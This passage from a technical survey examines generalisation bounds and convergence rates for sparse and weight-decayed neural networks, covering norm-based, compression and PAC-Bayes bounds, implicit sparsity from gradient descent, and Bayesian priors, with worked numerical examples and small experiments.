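The oracle inequalities bound the excess risk of a network that minimises the penalised objective, but training may never find that network. Bounds on the generalisation gap apply to whichever network training produces, because they hold for every network in a class at once. Adding such a bound to the measured training error gives an upper limit on the test error. Most of these results concern classification, with a loss between 0 and 1. The gap then can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information, and researchers call it vacuous.

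Gap bounds fall more slowly with n than bounds on the excess risk. Suppose there are M candidate networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every one of them is at most

√((log M + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

With log M = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.07. The corresponding term in the excess risk is of order (log M)/n, which is 0.01. It is smaller because the effect of the noise shrinks as the fitted network approaches f₀. The gap does not shrink in this way, because even for f₀ itself the average loss on n examples differs by chance from the expected loss by about 1/√n.

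### Counting weights or measuring their size

The older bounds come in two families. The first, parameter counting, replaces the class of networks with a finite list, as in the covering argument for sparse networks, but lets every weight be non-zero. For a network with T weights and L weight matrices (one more than the number of hidden layers), the bound is of order √(LT/n), up to logarithms. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights, and the MNIST digits. Even without the factor L, √(T/n) is about 20 in this case.

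No bound that depends only on the architecture could be much tighter. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, point out that large networks can fit random noise. A network that fits random labels in ten classes has a gap of about 0.9 between its training and test error, so a bound that covers every network of that size must be at least as large as that gap.

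Norm-based bounds use the size of the weights instead of their number. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe a well-known bound of order

R √(L/n) × (product of the Frobenius norms of all L matrices),

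where R is the largest length of an input. Its proof removes one layer at a time, and each removal multiplies the bound by that layer's norm.

The product of Frobenius norms can grow exponentially with depth even if no layer lengthens any vector. Ledent and colleagues take matrices that preserve length in r directions and send all others to zero. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of √r, so the product is r^(L/2). With r = 10, L = 8, R = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 126. Later results replace most of this product with the product of spectral norms, which is 1 in this example but reaches 256 if each of the eight matrices can double the length of a vector. The proof multiplies together the worst cases for each layer, although few real inputs meet the worst case in every layer.

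Parameter-counting bounds contain a similar product, but it is inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on the bound. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes both families of bounds as vacuous for modern networks.

### Few large weights and many small ones

Nong and Ledent combine the two approaches. Their simplest result covers networks with exactly S non-zero weights. With high probability, every such network satisfies

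gap ≤ constant × √(LS/n), up to logarithms,

plus a term of order L/√n. The number of non-zero weights replaces the total number. The proof covers the networks separately for each sparsity level and divides the permitted failure probability among the levels, so S can be whatever training produced. It also makes no difference how the other weights became zero. Unlike the theorems on sparse-penalised estimators, this one applies to pruned networks.

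Trained weights are often small but not zero, and for such weights Nong and Ledent use Σ|w|^p with p between 0 and 1. This sum approaches the L0 norm as p falls to 0 and equals the L1 norm at p = 1. A matrix with 100 entries of size 1 and 10,000 of size 0.001 has an L0 norm of 10,100, but the sum is only 416 at p = 0.5 and 110 at p = 1.

The proof splits each matrix into a few large entries and many small ones. Each entry larger than a threshold t adds at least t^p to the sum, so the sum limits the number of such entries. The proof covers them by parameter counting, which adds little to the bound when there are few entries and depends little on their size. The remaining entries may be numerous, but their sum of squares is at most t^(2−p) Σ|w|^p, so a norm-based argument can cover them with a contribution to the bound that depends mainly on their size. Ohn and Kim's proof instead sets the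 small weights to zero and treats the change in the output as an error, which is why it needs such a tiny τ.

With the same p in every layer, the resulting bound is of order

√(L/n) × γ^(-p/(p+2)) × (Σ Q_ℓ^(2p/(3p+2)))^((3p+2)/(2p+4)), up to logarithms.

The sum runs over the layers ℓ, and γ is a margin: the training loss counts an example as fully correct only if the right class beats every other by at least γ. Q_ℓ is the product of four quantities:

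- the largest input length R
- a width factor W_ℓ, equal to (nodes in layer ℓ) × √(nodes in the layer before) for hidden layers
- (Σ|w|^p)^(1/p) for the weights of layer ℓ
- the spectral norms of all the other matrices

As p goes to 0, the sum tends to S and the outer exponent to 1/2, which recovers √(LS/n). The norms matter more at larger p. Doubling all eight matrices at a fixed margin multiplies every Q_ℓ by 256. This multiplies the bound by 6.3 at p = 1 and 3.0 at p = 0.5, compared with 256 for a bound proportional to the product of spectral norms. The width factor, which Nong and Ledent regard as an artefact of the proof, also shrinks as p falls. For layers of 1,000 nodes, it multiplies the bound by about 32 at p = 1 and 8 at p = 0.5.

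The theorem holds for all values of p at once, and each layer can have its own value. A user can therefore train the network first and then pick the values that give the smallest bound. In a refined version, the measured size of the activations on the training data replaces the input length and the norms of the earlier layers.

### How sparse would a network have to be?

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. The table gives √(LS/n), without constants and logarithms, for a network with eight weight matrices.

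| Non-zero weights | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 |
| 6,250 | 1 |
| 62 | 0.1 |

The bound is informative only for networks with fewer than 6,250 non-zero weights, and it limits the gap to 10 percentage points only when there are about 62 or fewer. For a network with a million non-zero weights, the same limit would require 800 million images.

These figures are too optimistic because they omit the logarithms. For the earlier network with five hidden layers and 100 non-zero weights, the logarithm of the covering number was about 18,700 at n = 10,000. Substituting this for log M in the formula for M candidates gives 0.97, whereas √(LS/n) is 0.24.

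Nong and Ledent tested their bounds on CIFAR-10, using networks with three convolutional layers of 64, 128 and 256 channels followed by five fully connected layers. They trained versions with fully connected widths of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, using a penalty based on Σ|w|^p with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.001. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound was much smaller than a parameter-counting bound and grew less with width. At width 1,000, the three square matrices between fully connected hidden layers have 3 million weights, which alone put the parameter-counting term √(LT/n) at about 22. At width 400, they have 480,000 weights, which give 8.8.

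The best values of p rose when the refined version used measured activations. This is expected if the proof balances its two arguments, because better information about norms makes the norm-based part more useful. But the experiment compares the bounds with one another, not with the measured generalisation gap. Nong and Ledent acknowledge that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks at realistic scale, and say the same is true of every bound of this kind unless it uses some of the data to choose a reference network in advance.

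### Sparse connections and sparse activations

In a convolutional layer, each node receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Galanti and colleagues exploit this kind of sparsity, which the designer fixes before training. They use the norm of one filter, the small matrix applied to a single patch, instead of the norm of the layer's whole matrix.

The argument is easiest to follow in a tree with eight layers in which every node reads two others and no patches overlap, so the input has 2⁸ = 256 pixels. Each layer contributes a factor of 2 under the square root, and together these make 256. The proof ends at a single pixel, which has only about 1/256 of the image's squared length, so the factors cancel. For images of length 1, the bound is therefore of order ρ√(L/n), where ρ is the product of the filter norms. Treating each layer as a dense matrix gives a bound about 16,000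 times larger.

The factors don't cancel when patches overlap heavily. Eight layers of 3 × 3 patches give a factor of 9⁸, about 43 million, while a CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels. Nong and Ledent therefore count the result among those that grow exponentially with depth. The result also assumes a two-class problem and a network that fits every training label exactly.

Galanti and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 246,886 weights to separate two classes of synthetic photographs. With more than 10,000 training images, ρ/√n was below 1 and tracked the measured gap fairly closely. But the theorem's full bound also includes factors for depth, patch size and input size, and the depth factor alone is above 6 for this network.

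Muthukumar and Sulam start from sparse activations. If the value entering a node is far enough below zero, the node still outputs zero after a small change to the weights. Only the active part of the network can then transmit the change. Their bound adds three terms:

- the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly or with too small a margin
- a multiple of the share of examples on which too few nodes are safely inactive
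- a term of order √(D/n), where D grows with the squared distance between the trained weights and a set of reference weights

The method, called PAC-Bayes, requires the reference weights to be independent of the examples used in the bound. The product of layer norms affects only the first two terms, which have fixed limits, so the bound does not grow exponentially with depth.

On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 100 nodes, the bound was non-vacuous when the reference was a network trained on 5% of the data, but close to 1 when the reference was zero. The non-vacuous bound is therefore partly due to a good reference rather than to sparsity, especially since the training objective also penalised distance from the reference. Wider networks had a smaller active share, which helped keep the bound from growing quickly with width.

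Nong and Ledent compare the bounds for a single layer, assuming its weights are 0 or 1 and treating spectral norms and depth as constants. The table applies their formulas to a layer with 1,000 nodes on each side, 10,000 non-zero weights, at most 100 active nodes and n = 50,000.

| Bound | Quantity under the root, before dividing by n | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nong and Ledent | non-zero weights | 0.45 |
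| Parameter counting | all weights | 4.5 |
| Muthukumar and Sulam | non-zero weights × active nodes | 4.5 |
| Spectral norms | non-zero weights × width | 14.1 |

The assumption favours counting, because no weight is small without being zero. Norm-based bounds compare better when a layer has many tiny weights.

### Bounds from the L1 norm

Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks*, study the L1 norm in regression. They write a network as c·g, where the absolute weights of g add up to at most 1, and penalise only the scale c. Their main result is an oracle inequality for the exact minimiser, so it bounds the distance from f₀ at the training inputs and not the generalisation gap. The required penalty strength is of order

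(2/L)^L √(L log P) log n/√n,

where P is the number of weights and L, in this formula, the number of hidden layers. The noise must be sub-Gaussian and n large enough. The number of weights matters only through its logarithm, even if none of them is zero.

The factor (2/L)^L in the error shrinks with depth, to 0.000015 at L = 8, but c has to grow to compensate. A network that passes a positive input unchanged through eight hidden layers needs nine weights of 1, so c = 9⁹, or about 390 million. The product of c and (2/L)^L is then about 5,900, and it roughly doubles with each further layer.

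Taheri and colleagues also bound the expected loss on new inputs, but their bound is 1.01 times the loss of the true network plus terms that vanish as n grows. The extra 1% of the noise variance remains in the bound however large n is.

The 1/√n rate is a property of the class of ReLU networks with bounded L1 norms. In *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024) proved that, for large enough d, no method has a worst-case squared error below a constant times √(log d/n) over this class. This is consistent with the faster rate S/n for networks with S non-zero weights, because a bounded L1 norm allows any number of small weights. The covering number that Taheri and colleagues derive behaves as if approximation to within ε took about ε^(-2) weights. This corresponds to κ = 2 in the general rate n^(-2/(2+κ)), which gives n^(-1/2).

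### Compressing the trained network

The bounds that are most often non-vacuous come from compression. Suppose someone chooses a code before seeing the data, and the code describes the final network in b bits. A code can describe at most 2^b networks with b bits, so b log 2 takes the place of log M, and the gap is at most

√((b log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

Sparsity is one way to save bits. In the network with 41,601 weights, listing the positions of 100 non-zero weights takes about 1,010 bits, and storing each value in 8 bits takes another 800. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.25, compared with 0.97 from the covering number. The covering argument must allow for the worst possible effect of rounding, whereas compression lets us round the weights coarsely and measure the effect on the training error. Even so, a million non-zero weights at one bit each would give a bound of 2.6 at n = 50,000, before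 counting the bits for their positions.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used existing compression methods to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Their upper bounds on test error were 46% for MNIST and 96.5% for ImageNet. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) lowered these to 11.55% and 94.1%. Their best MNIST network took up only 0.38 kilobytes. The simple formula gives a gap of about 0.13 for a network of that size, but they used a sharper inequality.

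*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) bases its generalisation bounds for language models on quantisation, which stores each weight in a few bits. *Requential Coding* (2026) improves on these bounds by compressing models with self-generated training data. For models of different sizes trained once on the same 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve with size, as the true test loss does.

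A compression bound applies to the compressed network and, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out, need not hold for the original, which may behave differently. Compression also doesn't require sparse weights. Lotfi and colleagues restrict training to a random low-dimensional subspace, so the final weights are the initial ones plus a combination of fixed random directions. Almost none of these weights is zero, so the L0 norm is close to its maximum even though a few numbers describe the network.

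### Does sparsity cause the small gap?

A bound for sparse networks shows that sparsity is sufficient for a small gap if S is small enough, but not that sparsity is why actual networks generalise. Most of them have far more than 6,250 non-zero weights, and dense networks with vacuous bounds often generalise well too. Sparsity and good generalisation may also have a common cause. If the data follow a simple rule, a penalised network needs few weights and predicts well on new data. With random labels, the same training procedure would have to keep many more weights to fit the data.

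*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) makes the related objection that a numerically tight compression bound does not establish a causal explanation. Many networks reach almost zero training error, but a compressed copy may make many training errors, which count towards the bound. The bound therefore partly measures the quality of the compression. In the ImageNet result, the simple formula gives a gap of about 0.33 at 46.3 kilobytes, so most of the 94.1% bound probably comes from the compressed network's own training error.

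The same paper found that the complexity term in these bounds hardly changes with n, although the difficulty of learning depends on the amount of data. This objection is weaker, because a constant complexity is correct for a target such as 6x − 3, where three non-zero weights are right at every n. For a general smooth function, however, the best S grows with n, which a constant complexity would not reflect.

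Galanti and colleagues argue that sparsity helps cause generalisation. Their bound doesn't require nodes in a layer to share a filter, so they conclude that sparse connections, not weight sharing, are critical to the success of convolutional networks. Since the designer chooses the connections before training, this sparsity can't be a result of easy data. However, their proof doesn't show that networks perform equally well without weight sharing, and the networks in their experiments did share weights.

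Galanti and colleagues also respond to an earlier large-scale test in which norm-based bounds tended to be higher for networks with lower test error. Those networks used cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the norms after the network has fitted all the data. Galanti and colleagues instead used squared loss and controlled the norms. This difference may explain the earlier result, but it also means that the bound can change a great deal with the training method while the test error changes little.

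Nong and Ledent claim only that approximate sparsity restricts the set of functions and so contributes to generalisation. Their bound grows mildly with width, which supports this. But for the same networks, the rank-based bound of Ledent and colleagues was also much smaller than the parameter count, and rank is a different property from sparsity. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix with 1,000 non-zero entries is sparse but has full rank, while a matrix whose columns are all non-zero multiples of one dense column has rank 1 but is not sparse. When both bounds are small for the same network, we can't tell from them which property matters.

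An experiment to separate the explanations would have to change a network's sparsity while keeping the data and training error the same, and measure whether the generalisation gap changes. Nong and Ledent instead varied the width and used the same penalty throughout.

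## Can networks reach the same rates without a sparsity penalty?

The theorems on sparse networks establish the minimax rate for estimators that limit or penalise the number of non-zero weights, but most networks used in practice are dense. Researchers have found several ways to reach or nearly reach this rate without such a limit or penalty.

### Small dense networks

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem needs about S non-zero weights in a wide network, but it does not say where they are. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, proved that they can all sit in one small, fully connected network. Their estimator minimises the empirical risk over all ReLU networks of a given depth and width, with no limit on the size of the weights, and then cuts off the outputs at a multiple of log n. For α-smooth functions with α at least 1, they take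 a depth of order log n and a width of order

n^(d/(2(2α+d))).

Two neighbouring layers of this width have about n^(d/(2α+d)) connections between them, so the total number of weights has the same order as Schmidt-Hieber's S. For d = 4, α = 2 and n = 10,000, the width is 10 and each layer has 100 weights. The excess risk is of order n^(-2α/(2α+d)) log⁶ n. For functions built by composition, the rate is that of the step that is hardest to estimate.

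The construction uses every connection. It divides the input cube into M^(2d) small cubes and stores the derivatives of f₀ in each. This takes about M^(2d) numbers, which matches the number of connections between two layers of M^d nodes. The network first finds which of M^d coarse cubes contains the input, then which of the M^d smaller cubes inside that coarse cube. The constants are again enormous. For d = 4 and α = 2, the explicit condition on the width includes a factor of 163,840.

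A second version fixes the width and lets the depth grow like n^(d/(2(2α+d))) log n. It needs only about the square root of the previous number of weights, but the rate stays the same because the amount of noise a network can fit depends on the number of weights times the depth, as in the covering bound. This product is unchanged up to logarithmic factors.

Kohler and Langer present their theorem as evidence that sparsity is unnecessary. The theorem does remove the need for a separate sparsity constraint, but it still limits the number of weights, and a dense network of width 10 is also a network of width 10,000 with most weights set to zero. The main benefit is that fitting no longer involves a search over which weights are nonzero, though it is still a non-convex problem. The theorem covers a network whose empirical risk is minimal or very nearly so, whereas the paper's short Python example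 fits the network with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that may not reach such a minimum.

### Choosing the width on held-out data

Ohn and Kim reply that this estimator is not adaptive, because the right width depends on the unknown α. In the example, the formula gives a width of about 22 for α = 1, 10 for α = 2 and 5 for α = 4. Kohler and Langer suggest splitting the sample, training networks of several sizes on one part and keeping the one that predicts best on the other part. Their theorem does not cover this step, but the earlier bound for choosing among finitely many networks nearly does.

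Suppose we try the widths 2, 4, 8, up to 8,192, training on 5,000 observations and comparing the 13 networks on the other 5,000. With standard normal noise, that bound is twice the error of the best candidate plus 0.007. For large n and any α, one of the widths is within a factor of 2 of the right one, which changes only the constant in the error. The number of widths grows like log n, so the selection adds an error of order (log log n)/n, which is smaller than any of the minimax rates. Exact minimisers chosen this way therefore adapt to α, up to logarithmic factors. They also adapt to composition structure, since the user only has to find the width and a sufficient depth.

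The clipped L1 estimator adapts without setting any data aside, but this advantage largely disappears once users choose λ on held-out data too.

Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, object that comparing architectures would take a great deal of computation. This seems overstated for widths that double each time. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of weights, so if training time is proportional to that number, all 13 fits together take only about a third longer than the largest alone. Their stronger objection is that engineers use networks much larger than the theory recommends, and these often predict well, which a theorem about choosing a small network does not explain.

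### Weight decay as a hidden sparsity penalty

Engineers commonly train large networks with weight decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In linear regression, a squared penalty shrinks a coefficient without making it zero, but rescaling changes this in a ReLU network.

Take a hidden node with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v, and leave its bias unpenalised. Rescaling the node by a factor c leaves the function unchanged, but the penalty becomes λ times

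(c²w² + v²/c²)/2.

The weight decay penalty is smallest when c² = |v|/|w|, where it equals |wv|. For w = 4 and v = 1, rescaling both weights to 2 reduces the penalty from 8.5 to 4. Any minimiser must have |w| = |v| at every node, since otherwise rescaling would reduce the penalty further. Weight decay therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the products wv. With several inputs, the length ‖w‖ of the vector of incoming weights replaces |w|, and the penalty can remove whole nodes.

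Balancing works the same way for k factors, and Kolb and colleagues used it to obtain a penalty proportional to |θ|^(2/k) on a product θ. Their aim was to make single weights sparse, but the same penalty also arises wherever a signal passes through k layers that it does not share with other signals. With k = 12, a product of 0.0001 has 22% of the penalty of a product of 1.

For one hidden layer, Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, turned this equivalence into a rate. Their targets are functions that such networks can represent or approach while the sum of |v|‖w‖ over the nodes stays bounded, plus a linear function. This class includes functions with d + 1 square-integrable derivatives, and also much rougher functions g(w·x) that vary in only one direction. With normal noise, the excess risk of the best network is of order

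n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithms, and no method can do better. Linear estimators cannot beat n^(-3/(d+3)). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, these rates are 0.0055 and 0.12.

The general formula for sparse networks, n^(-2/(2+κ)), gives the same rate, because K nodes approximate these functions with an error of about K^(-(d+3)/(2d)), which makes κ = 2d/(d+3). The clipped L1 estimator should therefore attain this rate too, as long as the approximating weights stay within B. The estimator also converges faster for simpler targets such as g(w·x) with α = 2, where its rate is n^(-4/5), or 0.0006 at n = 10,000. For these targets, the weight-decay theorem gives only the rate for the whole class.

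Parhi and Nowak require at least n − d − 1 nodes but set no upper limit on the width, which is closer to practice than Kohler and Langer's small networks. However, the theorem assumes a global minimiser, and the right λ depends on the data and on the size of the sum of |v|‖w‖ for the target. They mention greedy algorithms, which add one node at a time, as an alternative to gradient descent, but each step requires a search for the best new node, the same difficulty that Pieper and Petrosyan faced.

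### Weight decay in deep networks

*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) studies deep networks that add the outputs of many parallel subnetworks, each with k layers of weights and a fixed width of order d. The subnetworks connect only at the final sum, so each can be rescaled independently, and weight decay is equivalent to a limit on Σ|aⱼ|^(2/k), where aⱼ is the overall scale of subnetwork j. This limit drives most of the subnetworks to zero. The paper's covering bound does not depend on the number of subnetworks, so adding more does not cause overfitting.

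The targets are Besov functions, as in Suzuki's theorem. For those whose smoothness is most uneven, the excess risk at the training inputs is of order n^(-r), up to logarithms, with

r = 2α(1 − 2/k)/(2α + d(1 − 2/k)),

plus a term that does not shrink with n but falls exponentially with k. As k grows, r approaches the minimax exponent 2α/(2α+d). The approach is slow. Take functions of one variable whose second derivative may jump but has bounded total variation, which corresponds to α = 3. The minimax exponent is 0.857, and the theorem gives 0.46 for k = 4 and 0.73 for k = 12. Linear estimators are limited to 0.833, so at a fixed depth the theorem shows an advantage over them only for more than 62 layers. If k grows like log n, the loss in the exponent costs only a constant factor and the extra term becomes negligible.

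The architecture does not depend on α, provided there are enough subnetworks, so the user only has to tune λ. The theorem assumes normal noise, fixed inputs, an exact minimiser and fairly smooth targets (α > d + 1 for the most uneven kind). Zhang and Wang do not know whether the theorem extends to ordinary networks, where many paths share each weight and rescaling one path therefore affects others. They note that weight decay still acts like an L1 penalty on any two successive layers, but that this alone does not produce the sparse sum of subnetworks their proof uses.

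In linear networks, where the layers have no activation function, weight decay favours low rank instead. A network with weight matrices B₁, …, B_k computes the single matrix A = B_k…B₁. Ledent and colleagues (2025) build on an earlier theorem that, in sufficiently wide layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

k Σ σᵢ^(2/k),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of A, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Compare a matrix with one singular value of √10 and a matrix with ten singular values of 1. With k = 1 both have a penalty of 10, but with k = 10 the penalties are 12.6 and 100. For linear networks, Ledent and colleagues bound the generalisation gap using a number of examples proportional to the rank times the number of inputs plus classes. With 1,000 inputs, 100 classes and rank 5, that is 5,500, compared with 100,000 entries in A. They do not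 bound the excess risk.

### Gradient descent from a small start

Gradient descent can also favour sparse solutions without any penalty. The clearest results concern linear regression with more coefficients than observations, where many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, write each coefficient as

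θⱼ = uⱼ^k − vⱼ^k

and start every uⱼ and vⱼ at s^(1/k), where s is a small number. All coefficients then start at zero. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

For k = 2, uⱼ grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so its growth is exponential. Suppose the loss pulls one coefficient upwards twice as strongly as another, and both pulls stay constant. When the first coefficient reaches 1, the second has reached only about √s, which is 0.1 for s = 0.01 and 0.001 for s = 10⁻⁶. A small starting value therefore lets the most useful coefficients grow before the others have moved noticeably.

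As s goes to zero, the final solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. This holds for every k ≥ 2, whereas explicit weight decay on k factors would penalise |θ|^(2/k). For the case where the L1 solution is unique, Matt and Stöger proved matching upper and lower bounds on how quickly the distance to it shrinks. The distance is of order s^(1−ϱ) for k = 2 and of order s for k ≥ 3, where ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. Among changes to the coefficients that leave the fit unchanged, ϱ is the largest reduction in L1 norm on the non-zero coefficients per unit of L1 norm added to the others. When ϱ = 0.9, making s a thousand times smaller only halves the distance for k = 2, but eventually divides it by a thousand for k ≥ 3.

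In the simulations, which had 60 observations and 300 coefficients, five of them truly non-zero, noise pushed ϱ close to 1. With k = 2, the estimate was less accurate than the L1 solution even when started from s = 10⁻⁷, but deeper versions matched the L1 solution's accuracy from a larger s.

None of this gives a minimax rate. The limiting solution fits the noise exactly, and the theorem identifies which of the exact fits gradient flow selects but does not bound that fit's prediction error. The model is also linear in the inputs.

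Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, do prove a rate for deep non-linear networks that gradient descent has actually trained. They point to an earlier result that very large networks can almost minimise the empirical risk and still miss the optimal rate, so their theorem prescribes the whole training procedure:

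- Each node after the first hidden layer keeps r randomly chosen connections to the previous layer, and the rest stay at zero throughout.
- The inner weights start at random values and the output weights at zero.
- No step size exceeds 1/n, and training stops once the step sizes add up to 1.

With the sigmoid activation, the excess risk is of order n^(-2α/(2α+d)), up to a power of log n. If the inputs lie close enough to a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d.

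This removes the unknown optimisation error from the bound, but only for networks too wide to build. The proof makes the network so wide that some of its random hidden nodes are, by chance, close to the ones a good approximation needs. Training then has to find suitable output weights. For d = 4 and α = 2, each node keeps at least 144 connections, there are at least three hidden layers, and the width must grow faster than n^2,488,330. The bound also includes a factor of log⁵¹ n. The method isn't adaptive, because the range of the initial input weights depends on α. Kohler and colleagues used a width of 2,000 in their simulations and chose this range and the stopping time on held-out data. The networks are still sparse, but their connections are selected at random rather than by a penalty.

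### Priors instead of penalties

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over networks, and updates it to a posterior using the data. Theorems for these methods show that almost all of the posterior probability ends up on networks within a certain distance of f₀, rather than bounding the error of one fitted network. The square of this distance is comparable to an excess risk.

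Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, use a spike-and-slab prior. Each weight is either exactly zero (the spike) or uniform between −1 and 1 (the slab). The prior makes all sets of S non-zero weights equally likely, and the probability of S itself falls exponentially, roughly like e^(-cS). A particular set among T weights therefore has prior probability proportional to e^(-cS) divided by the number of such sets. With normal noise of variance 1, taking −2/n times the logarithm puts this on the scale of the empirical risk:

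(2/n)(cS + log(number of sets of S weights)).

This is an L0 penalty with a λ that depends slightly on S. In the network with 41,601 weights, the logarithm is about 7 per non-zero weight at S = 100, so at n = 10,000, λ is 0.0014 plus 2c/n. The BIC penalty is 0.0009. Averaging over the values of the non-zero weights adds a further term to the penalty.

The posterior concentrates at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when α is unknown, because the data determine which S is plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) shows that this still holds if the last layer is fully connected. The posterior is hard to compute because it covers every possible set of non-zero weights.

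Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (2019) proves that the best sparse approximation is also near-minimax for α-smooth functions, and that the variational objective can select the architecture. Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, made the method practical by letting the on-off variables take values between 0 and 1, much like the gates of Louizos and colleagues. But the variational objective is also non-convex, and the 2019 paper leaves open whether algorithms find its optimum.

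Later priors adapt without setting weights exactly to zero. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) gives every weight of a deep ReLU network a heavy-tailed distribution, under which very large values are not extremely rare. The posterior adapts to the smoothness and intrinsic dimension of the target, up to logarithmic factors, and the prior does not need to sample an architecture.

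The log density of the prior suggests why this works. Suppose the prior has a scale of 0.0001, so that most weights are tiny. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 1 lowers the log density by 50 million under a normal prior, 10,000 under a Laplace prior and 18 under a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior. Under the Cauchy prior, a weight of 0.1 lowers it by 14, so the penalty varies little among weights well above the scale. The Cauchy prior therefore behaves much like a clipped penalty, although every weight is non-zero.

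Agapiou and colleagues examined the range between these cases, using densities proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p). A normal distribution has p = 2, a Laplace distribution has p = 1, and smaller values give heavier tails. They first consider an idealised regression with one input, in which the prior expects smoothness a but the true smoothness α is lower. The squared error is then of order

n^(-2α/(2α+1+p(a−α))).

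With α = 1, a = 3 and n = 10,000, this rate is 0.072 for p = 2, 0.025 for p = 1 and 0.0032 for p = 0.1, while the minimax rate is 0.0022. A matching lower bound shows that, for p up to 1, the method cannot converge faster than this. If p goes to zero in a suitable way as n grows, the method becomes fully adaptive, up to logarithmic factors. Similar adaptation holds for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for smoothness up to 2. These upper bounds are for a modified posterior that gives the data slightly less weight than Bayes' rule does.

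Weight decay, a squared penalty, corresponds to a normal prior on the weights. Earlier work found that the outputs of a network with k layers of normally distributed weights have tails like those of a density with p = 2/k, the same exponent as in Zhang and Wang's penalty. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that small p may mimic the effect of depth, but their network theorem covers only one hidden layer.

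### Adaptive, computable and deep

The table compares the routes with the clipped L1 penalty.

| Method | Adaptive? | What the guarantee covers | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped L1 penalty | yes | exact minimiser | deep |
| Dense network, width chosen on held-out data | yes | exact minimisers | deep |
| Weight decay, Parhi and Nowak | no, one class of targets | exact minimiser | one hidden layer |
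| Weight decay, Zhang and Wang | yes, with tuned λ and depth of order log n | exact minimiser | deep, parallel |
| Small initial weights, Matt and Stöger | no rate | gradient flow | linear |
| Gradient descent, Kohler and colleagues | no | trained network of impossible width | deep, randomly pruned |
| Spike-and-slab prior | yes | exact posterior | deep |
| Heavy-tailed prior, Castillo and Egels | yes | exact posterior | deep |

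Deep networks can therefore reach adaptive minimax rates without an explicit sparsity penalty. But every adaptive method in the table depends on a minimiser or posterior that nobody knows how to compute, so replacing the penalty still does not give guarantees for networks trained in practice.

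## What happens to accuracy in experiments?

The theorems describe exact minimisers, mostly at sample sizes beyond any real data set, so only experiments can show how accurate a trained sparse network is. Experimental results depend on how a study made its networks sparse, because a penalty, a fixed limit and pruning can produce different networks. They also depend on whether the sparse and dense networks used the same amount of computation.

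### Small simulated data sets

Ohn and Kim tested the clipped L1 penalty on six artificial regression problems with ten inputs, standard normal noise and 100 or 200 training observations. The targets were a linear function, the sine of the sum of the inputs, two more complicated compositions and two functions with jumps. Noise made up 5% of the response's variance in each problem. Ohn and Kim repeated every experiment 50 times and measured the error at 100,000 new inputs.

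The experiments compared the penalised network with a dense network of the same shape (five hidden layers of 100 nodes), kernel ridge regression, nearest neighbours and a random forest. The penalised network did best for all six targets, although its error varied more between repetitions than that of the three non-network methods.

Ohn and Kim's experiment does not establish that sparsity caused the difference in accuracy. They chose λ and τ on validation data but mention no such choice for the dense network, which they trained with Adam at a single learning rate. The experiment compares a tuned penalty with no penalty, and a dense network with tuned weight decay or early stopping might have closed part of the gap. The experiment also used different training algorithms for the two networks and did not hold computation fixed.

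The table gives the average share of non-zero weights in the penalised networks. The last column gives the share at n = 200 as a number of weights, out of 41,601.

| Target | n = 100 | n = 200 | Non-zero weights at n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.9% | 20.5% | 8,500 |
| Sine of the sum | 53.0% | 58.3% | 24,200 |
| First composition | 45.2% | 47.2% | 19,600 |
| Second composition | 37.4% | 39.3% | 16,300 |
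| First function with jumps | 65.9% | 67.4% | 28,100 |
| Second function with jumps | 61.6% | 67.0% | 27,900 |

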